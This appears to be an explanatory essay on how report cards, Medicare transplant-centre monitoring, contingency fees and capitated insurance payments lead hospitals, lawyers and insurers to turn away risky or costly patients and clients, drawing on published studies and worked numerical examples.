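A published death rate would include only the patients in the top row, where the reporting states did better. The larger Medicare study, however, found similar death rates among all heart-attack patients in reporting and non-reporting states. So patients in reporting states fairly clearly had fewer procedures, but it is much less clear that more of them died as a result.

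Bad ratings may also have made hospitals more cautious. Massachusetts officially identified four busy stenting programmes, at different times, as having unusually high mortality. Afterwards, the predicted death rate of the patients they treated fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. In a New York survey, 79% of the cardiologists who responded said the reports influenced whether they offered the procedure to high-risk patients. A later section considers a proposal to leave patients in shock out of the published figures.

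### Why doctors respond when patients don't

A bad rating would lose a surgeon patients if people used the reports to choose one. Jha and Epstein, in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006), found that ratings didn't affect a provider's market share. Yet patients who picked a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter.

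Some other studies did find that patients responded to report cards. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010) found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that poorly rated and unrated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost patients. *Start Spreading the News*, a study of hospital report cards in New York, cites earlier research in which hospitals flagged for high mortality lost patients relative to others, and other research that found minimal effects. So some surgeons probably risked losing patients over a bad rating, even if most patients never saw a report.

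Surgeons could also lose their careers. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reports that 20% of surgeons in the worst-performing quarter stopped doing bypass surgery after each New York report, compared with 5% of the rest. Such departures could lower the state's death rate without any surgeon improving. But the 31 surgeons who left had a median age of 61, and ten of the 18 who answered questions about their decision said the report had not influenced it. Nine surgeons were still doing bypass operations in other states, so some of the risk moved to patients there. In Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*, Epstein warned that driving out surgeons could have very unfortunate consequences if the reports identified the wrong ones.

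A surgeon may also dislike being worse than colleagues. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) used Pennsylvania's reports to separate this motive from the wish to attract patients. Surgeons responded to information about their performance that was new to them and had no bearing on patient demand, which suggests that a report can improve care even if no patient reads it. But pride in results can also make a surgeon reluctant to accept a patient who is likely to die.

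For a time, providers in Pennsylvania received their report cards but the public didn't. A study by Chen and Meinecke, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), found that providers did not select healthier patients in that period. The death rate also fell by only 0.05 percentage points. These findings seem to conflict with Kolstad's result, unless surgeons care more about their ratings when colleagues and neighbours can read them. If so, keeping reports private would remove much of the temptation to refuse patients, but also much of the pressure to improve.

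## Survival monitoring of transplant centers

From 2007, an American transplant centre with a bad survival rate could have to close, because Medicare could stop paying for its operations. Heart surgeons with bad report cards risked only losing some patients. *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007), a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set the program's first conditions for centres that transplant hearts, lungs, livers, kidneys and some other organs.

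### Which patients to list and which organs to accept

When a doctor refers a patient with kidney failure to a transplant centre, the centre's selection committee decides whether to put the patient on the waiting list. The centre makes a second decision when a donor's kidney becomes available. A national computer system ranks the compatible patients and contacts several of their centres at once, because a kidney becomes unusable after 24 to 36 hours. Each centre has one hour to accept or decline. *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024) explains that a centre can decline without telling the patient about the offer. *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System* reports that more than 80% of donated kidneys go to someone other than the patient with the highest priority. Many refusals are sensible, since a patient may have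 an infection that week or the kidney may be a poor match.

The one-year survival rate covers only people who had a transplant. It leaves out patients who never got onto the waiting list, those who died waiting and those whom the centre removed as too sick. It also doesn't count the organs a centre refused. According to Michigan Public (2016), American centres performed 6,729 liver transplants in 2014, while 1,821 people died on the liver waiting list and centres removed another 1,300 as too sick. The survival figures for that year's transplants therefore left out these 3,121 people, nearly half as many as they included.

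### The 2007 rule and the cost of a flag

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a federal contractor, calculates how many deaths and how many graft failures (failures of the transplanted organ) to expect at each centre, given its patients and donors. Every six months it reports on the transplants of a 2.5-year period. Under the rule, which Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out, Medicare flagged a centre if its deaths or its graft failures within a year crossed all three of these thresholds:

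- observed minus expected was greater than 3
- observed divided by expected was greater than 1.5
- the one-sided p-value was less than 0.05.

The p-value is the chance of a result at least that bad at a centre whose true performance is average. Each threshold protects a different kind of centre. With 1 expected death, a tiny centre could have 4 deaths and escape, because the difference is only 3. A centre with 4 expected deaths could have 8, because chance alone would produce that many slightly more than 5% of the time. A large centre with 20 expected deaths could have 30, because the ratio has to be above 1.5, but the 31st death would bring a flag. (These p-values assume that deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.)

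A single flag rarely threatened a centre's funding, but a second within five consecutive reports did. The centre then had 210 days to improve, persuade Medicare that there were mitigating factors, or close. Kasiske, Salkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Implications of Recent and Proposed Changes in the Regulatory Oversight*, counted 145 programmes that had been through this process by July 2015. Of these, 28 improved enough to comply, 55 were excused by Medicare, 45 had to sign an improvement agreement, and 17 lost their approval. Private insurers could also use the ratings to decide where to send patients. The new penalties were a large change, because before 2007 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the allocation system, had only twice recommended that the government withdraw a centre's certification.

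### A centre's best response

A centre that wants to avoid a flag has to weigh each transplant against the risk it adds. Let m be what the centre earns from the transplant, v the value it places on helping the patient, L the loss from a flag, and ΔP the amount by which accepting raises the chance of a flag. The centre accepts when

m + v > L × ΔP

Suppose a centre has 20 expected deaths and 30 actual ones, and one more death will get it flagged. If nothing else changes before the next report, accepting a patient with a 20% chance of dying raises the centre's chance of being flagged by about 20 percentage points, while accepting one with a 5% chance raises it by about 5. To offset the added risk of a flag, the centre needs four times as much reason to accept the riskier patient, even if the risk adjustment is perfectly accurate.

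If the same centre had time to treat many more patients, risky patients would improve its ratio more than safer ones would. A hundred transplants with a 20% risk of death would add 20 expected deaths and, on average, 20 actual ones, lowering the ratio to 50/40, or 1.25. A hundred with a 5% risk would lower it only to 35/25, or 1.4.

That calculation depends on the centre trusting the risk model. If the hundred risky patients are sicker than their records show, and 35 die instead of 20, the ratio rises to 65/40, or about 1.63. On average, a patient pushes a centre towards the limit if the patient's true risk is more than 1.5 times the predicted risk.

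Kasiske and colleagues, who worked for the registry that produces the ratings, called it "ill-conceived and ineffective" to avoid suitable high-risk transplants, provided that the model measures the risk. An analysis they cite found no relationship between the number of high-risk transplants a programme performed and its rating. This is good evidence about a typical centre over several years, but it wouldn't reassure a centre that is one death away from being flagged. Kasiske and colleagues also acknowledge that many centres believed risky transplants would hurt their ratings, and such a belief can lead to refusals even if it is mistaken.

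### Removals from the waiting list

The system for allocating livers gives priority to the sickest patients, so a centre that removes them from the list works against it. Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues (2016), in *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, followed 90,765 adults on the waiting lists of 102 centres from April 2002 to December 2012. They compared the trend in removals for severe illness before and after the Medicare rule. Removals jumped by 16% when the rule took effect and then rose by about 3% a quarter. The death rate in the year after transplant didn't change significantly.

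According to UMass Medical School (2016), centres removed 2,311 people from waiting lists in the five years before the rule and 4,300 between mid-2007 and 2012. Much of this increase would probably have happened without the rule. *The Impact of CMS Policy on Delisting of "Too Sick" Liver Transplant* (Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues, 2016), a conference abstract of the same study, reports that the quarterly trend changed by a factor of only 1.01. Removals must therefore already have been rising by about 2% a quarter, or roughly 50% over five years.

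The sudden 16% jump is better evidence that the rule had an effect, but the rule applied to every centre at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. It is also unclear how many of these patients a transplant would have helped, because doctors, as Dolgin pointed out, have no common definition of "too sick to transplant".

Dolgin and colleagues took the unchanged death rate after transplant as a sign that the policy had failed, but a study could easily miss the effect of the extra removals on that rate. There were only about 70 a year. Even if half of those people would have died within a year of a transplant, operating on all of them would have raised the national death rate by at most half a percentage point.

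*Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2016) used the records of 315,796 kidney transplant candidates from 2007 to 2014. Centres that never had a low rating removed 44.6 people per 1,000 patient-years from the waiting list as "too sick" or for "other" reasons, compared with 68.0 at centres with at least one low rating. The gap remained after adjustment for the patients' risks, and centres with more low ratings removed more people.

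Centres with poor results may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the same centres before and after a low rating is more informative. Afterwards, removals from the waiting list rose by 28.6 per 1,000 patient-years and transplants fell by 11.9. Deaths among the people removed fell by 67.5 per 1,000 patient-years, which suggests that these centres had begun to remove healthier patients. Some centres may have been removing people who no longer wanted a transplant, since the figures include removals for "other" reasons. That wouldn't explain the fall in transplants, but centres that were losing referrals and insurance contracts might have done fewer transplants without becoming more selective.

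### Refused organs

Ng's study of kidney offers gives the clearest evidence that centres changed their behaviour before Medicare flagged them. The registry's risk model is public, and surgeons told Ng that their centres had used it to track their own ratios. He reconstructed each centre's ratio on the day of each offer between 2003 and 2012. He then compared decisions before and after 2007 at centres near the limit and at centres with ratios below 0.5, which were at little risk of being flagged. For a centre at the limit, the rule reduced the chance of accepting a kidney by 6.1 percentage points, or 22%.

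Small centres, whose ratios depend more on luck, cut back more than large ones. Centres with ratios of up to about 1.2 were more reluctant to accept medium-risk and high-risk transplants than low-risk ones. Closer to the limit, centres became more reluctant about all transplants, with no significant difference by risk. The calculation above implies that the difference should be greatest near the limit, so either centres there became cautious about everything or Ng's estimates were too imprecise to show the difference.

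The refusals don't seem to have wasted many kidneys. The share of unused kidneys stayed roughly stable, and Ng infers that other centres accepted the refused ones for patients further down the list. He found little change in deaths within a year of a patient's first offer, and concluded that the rule mainly moved transplants from some patients to others. A year is a short time to look for harm, because dialysis can keep kidney patients alive while they wait. Liver patients have no equivalent treatment, so this result may not apply to them.

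How centres respond to a flag is less clear. Ng (2024), in *Do transplant centers change strategies after a poor performance*, first found that flagged centres transplanted about 26% fewer high-risk kidneys than other centres, but also about 24% fewer low-risk kidneys. Ng then compared centres just above the thresholds with centres just below, which should be similar apart from the flag, and found no significant change in the use of high-risk kidneys or in the age, weight or diabetes status of newly listed patients.

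This is weak evidence that flags have no effect, because it comes from only 59 to 67 observations and the estimate for high-risk kidneys is compatible with anything from a fall of more than 80% to a doubling. When Ng fitted a line or a curve to all 2,278 observations, flagged centres performed significantly fewer transplants. He preferred the smaller comparison because the line and the curve fitted the data poorly.

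In *Kidney offer acceptance at programs undergoing a Systems Improvement Agreement*, Bowring, Massie and colleagues (2018) studied 14 kidney programmes that Medicare had repeatedly flagged and required to improve. The conference version, *Reduction in Kidney Offer Acceptance at Centers Undergoing Systems Improvement Agreements* (2017), reported that such centres accepted fewer of the kidneys they were offered. These programmes had the most to lose, so they may have reacted more strongly than centres flagged only once.

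### From one measure to four

In May 2016 CMS raised the ratio that put a centre's funding at risk from 1.5 to 1.85, because national survival had improved, which made the average harder to match, and because centres might be avoiding usable organs. Kasiske and colleagues thought this was a mistake. In their simulations, the new rule caught 29% of poor programmes (those with a true ratio above 1.5), down from 35%. Flags became more reliable, with 73% of flagged programmes truly poor, up from 62%. They saw little evidence that the looser rule would lead to more transplants.

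Medicare later stopped requiring existing centres to pass an outcome test for re-approval, and CMS deleted the guidelines for that test from its inspection manual. Centres seeking their first approval must still meet the 1.85 limit, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw.

OPTN continued its own reviews, which had also relied on survival after transplant. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) replaced that single test with four measures. Each measure is the ratio of a program's actual figure to the figure expected for its patients and donors. OPTN reviews a program if there is more than a 50% probability that its ratio is beyond the limit.

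| Measure | Limit for adult transplants | Limit for children's transplants | Planned start, no earlier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft failure in the first 90 days | Above 1.75 | Above 1.60 | July 2022 |
| Graft failure from day 90 to one year | Above 1.75 | Above 1.60 | July 2022 |
| Acceptance of organ offers | Below 0.30 | Below 0.35 | July 2023 |
| Death after listing and before transplant | Above 1.75 | Above 1.75 | July 2024 |

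Evidence supported looking beyond survival after transplant. Wey, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Association of pretransplant and posttransplant program ratings with candidate mortality after listing*, followed 104,063 people who joined the kidney waiting list between 2011 and 2014, whether or not they received a transplant. A centre's rating for graft survival had no apparent association with these candidates' risk of death. Each step up a five-step scale for the centre's transplant rate was associated with a 5% lower risk, or 10% for liver patients. Lung patients, however, did better at centres with good graft survival. They also did better at centres with average transplant rates than at those with high or low rates, so accepting more organs isn't always better for patients.

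The measure of deaths before transplant includes most people who die after a centre has removed them from the list, so a centre can no longer improve its figures by removing a patient who is about to die. It can still decline to list such a patient in the first place. In comments on OPTN's website in 2021, the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania warned that centres would wait to list patients until a transplant was almost certain, and Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that some centres were already holding patients back. Both hospitals had an interest in lighter monitoring, but the incentive they described is real. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* proposes counting results from the day of listing, which would also miss anyone a centre never lists.

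Massachusetts General's other objection was that centres could improve their acceptance rate by using filters, which tell the allocation system not to send them certain kinds of organ. Suppose a centre accepts 7 of the organs it is offered, where the average centre would have accepted 25. Its ratio is 7/25, or 0.28. If it filters out offers it would have refused, of which the average centre would have accepted 5, its ratio rises to 7/20, or 0.35, which is above the limit, even though it accepts no more organs than before. The filter may still help, because those organs reach a willing centre sooner. But it can harm a patient at the first centre for whom one of them would have been suitable.

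The share of donated kidneys that went unused reached a record 27.9% in 2023, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. OPTN planned to start reviewing offer acceptance no earlier than July 2023, so the figure is a baseline rather than a test of the new measures. For later years, researchers will have to separate the effect of these measures from that of IOTA, a Medicare payment model for kidney transplants.

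## How contingency-fee lawyers screen cases

An American lawyer who works for a contingency fee takes a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and gets nothing if the case fails. The fee for winning therefore depends on how much the client lost. Even an excellent claim can be a hard case if winning it would pay the lawyer too little.

Krishnan and Kritzer (1999) point out in *Lawyers Seeking Clients, Clients Seeking Lawyers* that a contingency fee pays for financing and insurance as well as legal work, because the lawyer advances the costs of the case and absorbs the loss if it fails. They compare a lawyer's caseload to a portfolio of risky investments.

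The acceptance rule from the earlier model still applies, with a share of the damages in place of a fixed bonus. Let s be the lawyer's share, p the chance of winning, D the damages, h the hours of work, w the value of an hour spent on something else, and K the expenses the lawyer expects not to get back. The lawyer takes the case when

s × p × D − wh − K > 0

Suppose a careless driver hits two pedestrians, and each breaks a leg. Each has $10,000 in medical bills and could claim another $10,000 for pain. One is a builder who also lost $70,000 in wages, and the other is retired. Each has an 80% chance of winning, and each case would take 60 hours of a lawyer's time, worth $125 an hour, and $1,500 in expenses.

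| | Builder | Retired pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Lawyer's expected fee, at one third | $24,000 | $5,333 |
| Cost of hours and expenses | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Lawyer's expected gain | $15,000 | −$3,667 |

The lawyer refuses the retired pedestrian's case, and would refuse it even if winning were certain, because a third of $20,000 is $6,667, which is less than the $9,000 the case would cost the lawyer. With an 80% chance of winning, the damages would have to reach $33,750 for the lawyer to break even on average.

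### Whom lawyers turn away

In 1995, the political scientist Herbert Kritzer surveyed Wisconsin lawyers about their contingency-fee work. On average, they accepted 46% of the people who contacted them, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Think You Know Lawyers?* (1997). In *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, Kritzer later reweighted the 455 usable answers because the sample had too few general-practice lawyers, and the average rose to 49%. That average counts every lawyer equally, but busy lawyers turned away a larger share of people, so a randomly chosen prospective client had a 34% chance of being accepted.

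Lawyers who heard from up to 75 people a year accepted about half of them, while the seven who heard from more than 1,000 accepted 8%. Having more people to choose from may have made those seven choosier, but they probably also heard from more people with no case. Krishnan and Kritzer describe a firm whose television advertisements brought ten or more calls a day. Its lawyers were happy if a week of calls produced two or three cases.

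Kritzer argues that contingency-fee lawyers act as gatekeepers, keeping weak claims out of court because such claims don't pay. The reasons lawyers gave for refusing cases support much of this argument. They attributed 47% of refusals to doubts that they could show the other side was legally responsible, 17% to low damages alone, and 13% to both. The remaining refusals were for other reasons, such as the case falling outside the lawyer's field.

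These are lawyers' own estimates, and nobody checked whether the refused claims were weak. Taken at face value, they imply that lawyers turned away about one in nine of the people who contacted them solely because the damages were too low. Some of those people may have found another lawyer, but any lawyer with similar costs would have made the same calculation.

Texas lawyers were more selective. Kritzer reports a survey by Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin in which lawyers who represent injured people accepted 27% of callers on average. The rate was 35% among lawyers with the most routine cases and 18% among those with the largest. The lawyers recalled accepting 36% five years earlier, when they received more calls. Lawyers probably don't refuse callers mainly for lack of time, because then the acceptance rate should have risen as calls fell. The cases may have become weaker or less profitable,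 although the comparison depends on the lawyers' memories.

### Brickman's objection

Lester Brickman, a law professor and the best-known critic of contingency fees, argues that lawyers charge a standard percentage regardless of how risky a case is or how much work it will take. He objects that if lawyers refuse the risky cases, the clients they accept should not have to pay a large premium for risk.

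The risk of earning no fee varies by type of case. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026) cites figures from Kritzer in which 42.9% of medical malpractice cases ended with no fee, compared with 3% of car-accident cases. With a one-third fee, a lawyer can expect about 32 cents for each dollar of damages at stake in a car-accident case and 19 cents in a malpractice case. The car-accident client pays the same percentage even though the lawyer takes much less risk of going unpaid.

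Kritzer replies that besides the risk of losing, the lawyer doesn't know how much the client will recover, how many hours the case will take or when the money will arrive. One lawyer he observed spent about 300 hours on a case that settled for $60,000. After paying for a paralegal's time, the lawyer made about $40 an hour, compared with a normal rate of $175.

Kritzer estimated that the Wisconsin cases earned lawyers a median of $167 an hour and an average of $345. The same lawyers charged a median of $125 an hour for work they billed by the hour. A few very profitable cases raised the average, which fell to $181 without the top tenth of cases. Brickman objected that the survey should have covered only injury specialists and that it had missed the large fees. In *Advocacy and Rhetoric vs. Scholarship and Evidence* (2004), Kritzer replied that, before reweighting, the specialists' median was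 about $160 an hour, compared with about $115 for other lawyers, and that his data included several fees of $1 million or more.

These figures are good evidence that lawyers don't routinely receive windfalls. They don't fully refute Brickman's argument, because a lawyer with a modest average return could still be overcharging clients with easy cases. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar agree with him on this point. They examined 500 injury lawyers' websites and found that fewer than 5% stated a fee percentage, so clients could hardly compare prices. Fees do vary somewhat, though. In Wisconsin, about 60% of agreements set a flat third, while 31% had a percentage that varied, usually with how far the case went.

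Engstrom and Holland-Stergar argue that lawyers who don't compete on price instead spend money to attract the most profitable clients. Advertisements aimed at people with spinal or motorcycle injuries are among the most expensive on Google. This resembles "creaming" in Ellis's model, where providers try to attract profitable patients.

The remedy that Brickman and others proposed in 1994 could make lawyers refuse more people. It would have limited the fee in cases that settled early to 10% of the first $100,000 and 5% of the rest. Kritzer calculated that the median car-accident claimant with a lawyer received $7,500 for their injuries. A 10% fee on that would be $750, which pays for six hours of work at $125 an hour.

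### Damage caps and clients without lost wages

Many American states limit damages in malpractice cases, often by capping awards for pain and other non-economic losses. In 1975 California capped these awards at $250,000 and introduced a sliding scale for lawyers' fees. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a 2004 study by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that the sliding scale cut lawyers' fees by 46%, and that the scale and the cap together cut them by 60%.

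A cap on non-economic damages does most harm to people who have little lost income to claim. Suppose a hospital's mistake kills a retired woman, and a jury would award her family $600,000, all of it non-economic. With a 57% chance of a fee and a one-third share, the lawyer's expected fee is about $114,000. A $250,000 cap reduces that to about $48,000. If the case would cost $80,000 in hours and experts, the lawyer would take it only without the cap. If the patient had been a well-paid engineer whose family was claiming $600,000 in lost wages, the cap would make no difference. A child who needs decades of care can have very large economic damages, but the family of a child who dies usually can't show much lost income.

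The evidence that caps reduce access comes mostly from asking lawyers what they would do, and lawyers have an obvious interest in saying they would take fewer cases. In a 2006 survey, Daniels and Martin found that damage caps led to a "meaningful" fall in the number of lawyers willing to take hypothetical malpractice claims. Steven Garber and colleagues at RAND put hypothetical cases to nearly 3,000 injury lawyers in 42 states and the District of Columbia, and found that fee limits also made them less likely to accept a case.

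In an older study of actual claims, the economist Patricia Danzon found that fee limits had no systematic effect on the number of malpractice claims. But the study treated all limits alike, including some too high to affect anyone's fee. Fee limits plausibly reduce claims, since lower fees make fewer cases worth taking, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Being turned away matters a lot to malpractice victims, because hardly anyone succeeds without a lawyer. In one study that Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite, people without a lawyer had started only 0.1% of the claims that led to a payment.

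### Settling early to save hours

After accepting a case, the lawyer decides how much work to put into it. Kritzer gives the example of a claim worth at most $25,000. The lawyer can settle it for $10,000 after 10 to 20 hours, or win the full amount at trial after 100 to 150 hours. With a 25% fee for settling and 33% for a trial, the settlement pays the lawyer $125 to $250 an hour and the trial $55 to $83. The client would keep $7,500 from the settlement and $16,750 from the trial, before expenses. The lawyer does better by settling, and the client usually can't tell whether $10,000 is a good offer. (A real trial could also be lost, so some clients would sensibly prefer the settlement.)

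Krishnan and Kritzer argue that the need for future clients restrains lawyers. On average, lawyers in the Wisconsin survey got 25% of their clients through recommendations from former clients and 19% through referrals from other lawyers. People with similar injuries compare their settlements, and a lawyer who always settles cheaply will also get lower offers from insurers. Kritzer found that in 18% of cases with a recovery, the lawyer took less than the contract allowed, sometimes to avoid receiving more than the client. But a lawyer may also cut the fee to persuade a client to accept an offer. Kritzer's evidence shows that lawyers care about their reputations, but it doesn't measure how much more their clients could have recovered.

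Reputation also affects which clients lawyers accept. One lawyer Kritzer observed was more willing to take a marginal case if someone had referred the client, because he wanted the referrals to continue.

### Hourly fees, conditional fees and legal aid

The retired pedestrian's claim is worth bringing because it would cost $9,000 and has an 80% chance of recovering $20,000, an expected gain of $7,000. The contingency-fee lawyer refuses it because the lawyer would pay all the costs and receive only a third of the damages. A lawyer paid by the hour would accept, but the client would need $9,000 in savings and would have a one-in-five chance of losing it. An hourly lawyer also has a reason to work too many hours rather than too few.

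People without savings often can't hire a lawyer except on a contingency fee. Kritzer warned that if governments banned these fees, people would need legal insurance, which the poorest couldn't afford. Making the loser pay the winner's costs would force middle-class claimants to risk their savings. Legal aid can pay a lawyer regardless of the size of the claim, but it needs public money, and governments ration it.

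England tried a different kind of no-win, no-fee contract. From 1995, lawyers could charge nothing for a loss and up to double their normal fee for a win. At double fees, and ignoring expenses, any case with a better than even chance of winning is worth taking, whatever the size of the claim. The retired pedestrian's lawyer would expect 0.8 × $15,000, or $12,000, against costs of $9,000, and would accept. But somebody has to pay $15,000 in fees to recover $20,000. Under a 1999 law, the English government, which wanted to spend less on legal aid, let winning claimants recover the extra fee from the defendant.

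### Fee caps in Nevada and California

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar count thirteen American states that cap contingency fees only in malpractice cases. They consider these the worst cases to cap because they are so risky and expensive. Uber backed a broader cap, a Nevada ballot initiative that would have limited all contingency fees to 20%. Nevada's Supreme Court blocked the initiative in January 2025 because its description for voters was misleading.

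In October 2025 Uber filed a California initiative to cap lawyers' fees at 25% in car-crash cases. Lawyers there usually take 33% to 40%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Uber — a target of car crash lawsuits — pushes for law* (2026). The lawyers said thousands of people with small or difficult cases would be unable to find a lawyer. Uber said nothing in the measure would prevent victims from getting one, and that it was aimed at lawyers who push clients into expensive surgery to increase their own fees. By early 2026 Uber had spent about $32.5 million on the initiative, and its opponents had committed about $55 million to fighting it and promoting rival measures, according to myMotherLode's *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors*.

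Uber's measure and the lawyers' measure to make ride-hailing companies liable for sexual misconduct during rides both qualified for the November 2026 ballot. Qualifying did not guarantee a vote, because sponsors could still withdraw their measures before 25 June, as Mass Transit's *CA* noted. Two days before that deadline, LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026) reported that Democratic leaders were making deals with interest groups to remove controversial measures.

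A 25% cap would help the builder in the example above, who would pay $7,500 less after a win. The lawyer would still expect $18,000 for $9,000 of work and expenses. But the cap would raise the lowest damages worth a lawyer's time from $33,750 to $45,000, and Nevada's 20% cap would raise them to $56,250. A lawyer who would accept a $40,000 claim for a one-third fee would turn it down under either cap unless they could do the case in fewer hours.

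## How insurers paid a fixed rate attract healthy members

A health insurer under capitation receives the same payment for a member regardless of how much care that member uses or whether they recover. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, so it would rather avoid people who will cost too much. Expensive members are therefore its hard cases, like the claims that contingency-fee lawyers turn away because they would bring in too little money.

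Medicare Advantage lets Americans on Medicare get their cover from a private insurer instead of the government's traditional programme. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, did so in 2025. For each member, Medicare pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by a risk score, which depends mainly on the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. MedPAC expects the payment to average $16,242 in 2026. A fixed payment gives the insurer a reason to prevent illness and avoid useless treatment, but also a reason to care who joins.

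Suppose Medicare pays an insurer $12,000 a year for each of two women. Both are 72 and have diabetes on their records, so they have the same risk score. One rarely sees a doctor, and the insurer expects her care to cost about $9,000, allowing for a possible hospital stay. The other sees several specialists, and it expects her care to cost about $15,000. The insurer expects to make about $3,000 on the first woman and lose about $3,000 on the second.

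With 1,000 members of each kind, the insurer breaks even. If 100 of the costlier members leave for traditional Medicare and 100 people of the cheaper kind join from it, the insurer makes $600,000. To make as much by managing care better, it would have to cut the cost of its members' care by 2.5%. Medicare loses the same $600,000, because it now spends $15,000 instead of $12,000 on each person who left the insurer, and $12,000 instead of $9,000 on each person who joined it.

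### Selecting members without refusing anyone

Medicare Advantage insurers have to accept every eligible applicant. So do insurers in the exchanges, the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created for people who buy their own insurance. Neither can charge sick people higher premiums, but both have considerable freedom over what they sell.

An insurer can deter people with multiple sclerosis by putting their drugs in the most expensive category of its drug list. It can also leave a famous cancer hospital out of its network, which matters little to people who don't expect to need it. *Screening in Contract Design* (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2017) cites Mark Shepard's study of "star" hospitals in a Massachusetts insurance exchange as one of the few to document this kind of behaviour. The paper also cites research on advertising, which an insurer can aim at healthy people without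 changing its cover.

Extra benefits may also attract healthy members. In 2026 Medicare will pay insurers an average of $2,660 per member for extras and lower charges, and people in MedPAC's focus groups said these were the main reason they chose Medicare Advantage. A gym membership appeals most to people fit enough to use it, so offering one to attract them can be creaming, in Ellis's sense. But insurers also spend this money on hearing and eye care, which many sick people want, so a long list of extras isn't by itself evidence that an insurer is selecting healthy members.

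Poor service affects people who have already joined. If doctors need the insurer's approval before each treatment, a patient who has a scan every month will notice this much more than a member who has a check-up once a year. MedPAC cites five studies in which insurers' membership became more profitable because some people switched to traditional Medicare. These studies don't prove that insurers drove anyone out, because people who fall seriously ill may start to value being free to choose their doctors.

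### Drug lists in the insurance exchanges

Geruso and colleagues tested whether exchange insurers design their drug lists to deter unprofitable patients. To identify these patients, they used the insurance claims of 11.7 million people outside the exchanges. For each person, they compared the cost of care with what an exchange insurer would have received: the premium, a risk-adjustment payment and a reinsurance payment towards very large bills. They then grouped people by which of 220 drug classes they used.

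For most classes, the payments roughly matched the costs. Patients on one class of angina drugs cost $24,129 a year on average, far more than the premium, but brought the insurer $25,758. Patients on the class that includes Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, cost about $61,000 and brought in about $47,000, so an insurer would lose about $14,000 on each. Women taking certain fertility drugs were also unprofitable, because the risk-adjustment formula didn't include infertility.

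The researchers then compared the 2015 drug lists of 501 exchange plans with those of about 3,200 employers' plans. An employer that insures its own workers doesn't receive these payments and can't easily shed its costly members, so it should have no reason to care which patients the exchange formula underpays for. But both kinds of plan have a reason to restrict drugs that are poor value. The researchers counted a drug as restricted if the plan left it off the list, required approval in advance, or put it in a category where patients usually pay a percentage of the price.

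| Share of drugs restricted | Profitable class (90th percentile) | Unprofitable class (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange plans | 53% | 76% |
| Employer plans | 43% | 45% |

Exchange plans were generally stricter, but the gap was much wider for the drugs that unprofitable patients take. If one of these drugs costs $4,000 a month, a patient who pays 20% of the price owes $800, while the flat charge in a lower category might be about $100.

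Exchange plans restricted even the cheapest drugs in unprofitable classes, including generics, so steering patients from expensive drugs to cheaper ones that work as well doesn't explain these results. The pattern was stronger for the most popular drugs, which patients are perhaps most likely to look up before choosing a plan. It also held when comparing exchange and employer plans that used the same company to manage their drug lists. On average, the drugs in a class made up only 6% of the total medical costs of the patients who took them, so insurers seem to have been responding to a patient's total expected costs.

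Federal rules required exchange plans to cover at least one drug in every class but didn't set the drug's price category. *Screening in Exchanges* (Geruso 2017) reports that the federal health department considers it a possible sign of discrimination when a plan puts most or all of the drugs for a condition in the most expensive categories.

Geruso and colleagues had no data linking members' illnesses to the plans they chose, so they couldn't tell how many patients went elsewhere. If every insurer restricts the same drugs, patients may not be able to find a better plan. Healthy people are also worse off, because they can't buy a policy that would cover those drugs well if they later developed multiple sclerosis.

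Whether an insurer gains by avoiding a patient depends as much on the payment as on the cost of care. People with kidney failure are among Medicare's most expensive patients, but in 2023 Medicare paid Medicare Advantage insurers 12% more for them than their medical care cost. MedPAC found no meaningful selection for or against them.

### How MedPAC estimates selection

Medicare will pay Medicare Advantage insurers a projected $615 billion in 2026. MedPAC estimates that this is $76 billion, or 14%, more than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. It attributes $57 billion of the difference to favourable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. These people needn't be healthy, since even a man with heart failure is profitable if his care costs $20,000 and his risk score predicts $25,000.

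Nobody can observe what a Medicare Advantage member would have cost in traditional Medicare in the same year, so MedPAC starts with people who switched from traditional Medicare. It divides each person's spending in their last full year before switching by the amount predicted from their risk score. Someone who spent $13,650 when the prediction was $15,000 has a ratio of 91%.

That ratio may not last, because a person who spent unusually little in one year will often spend more later. To allow for this, MedPAC matches the people who switched with people who stayed in traditional Medicare and had similar ratios at the start. It also matches them on how long they lived and, for most, on whether they had Medicaid. It then applies the average change in the ratios of those who stayed to those who switched.

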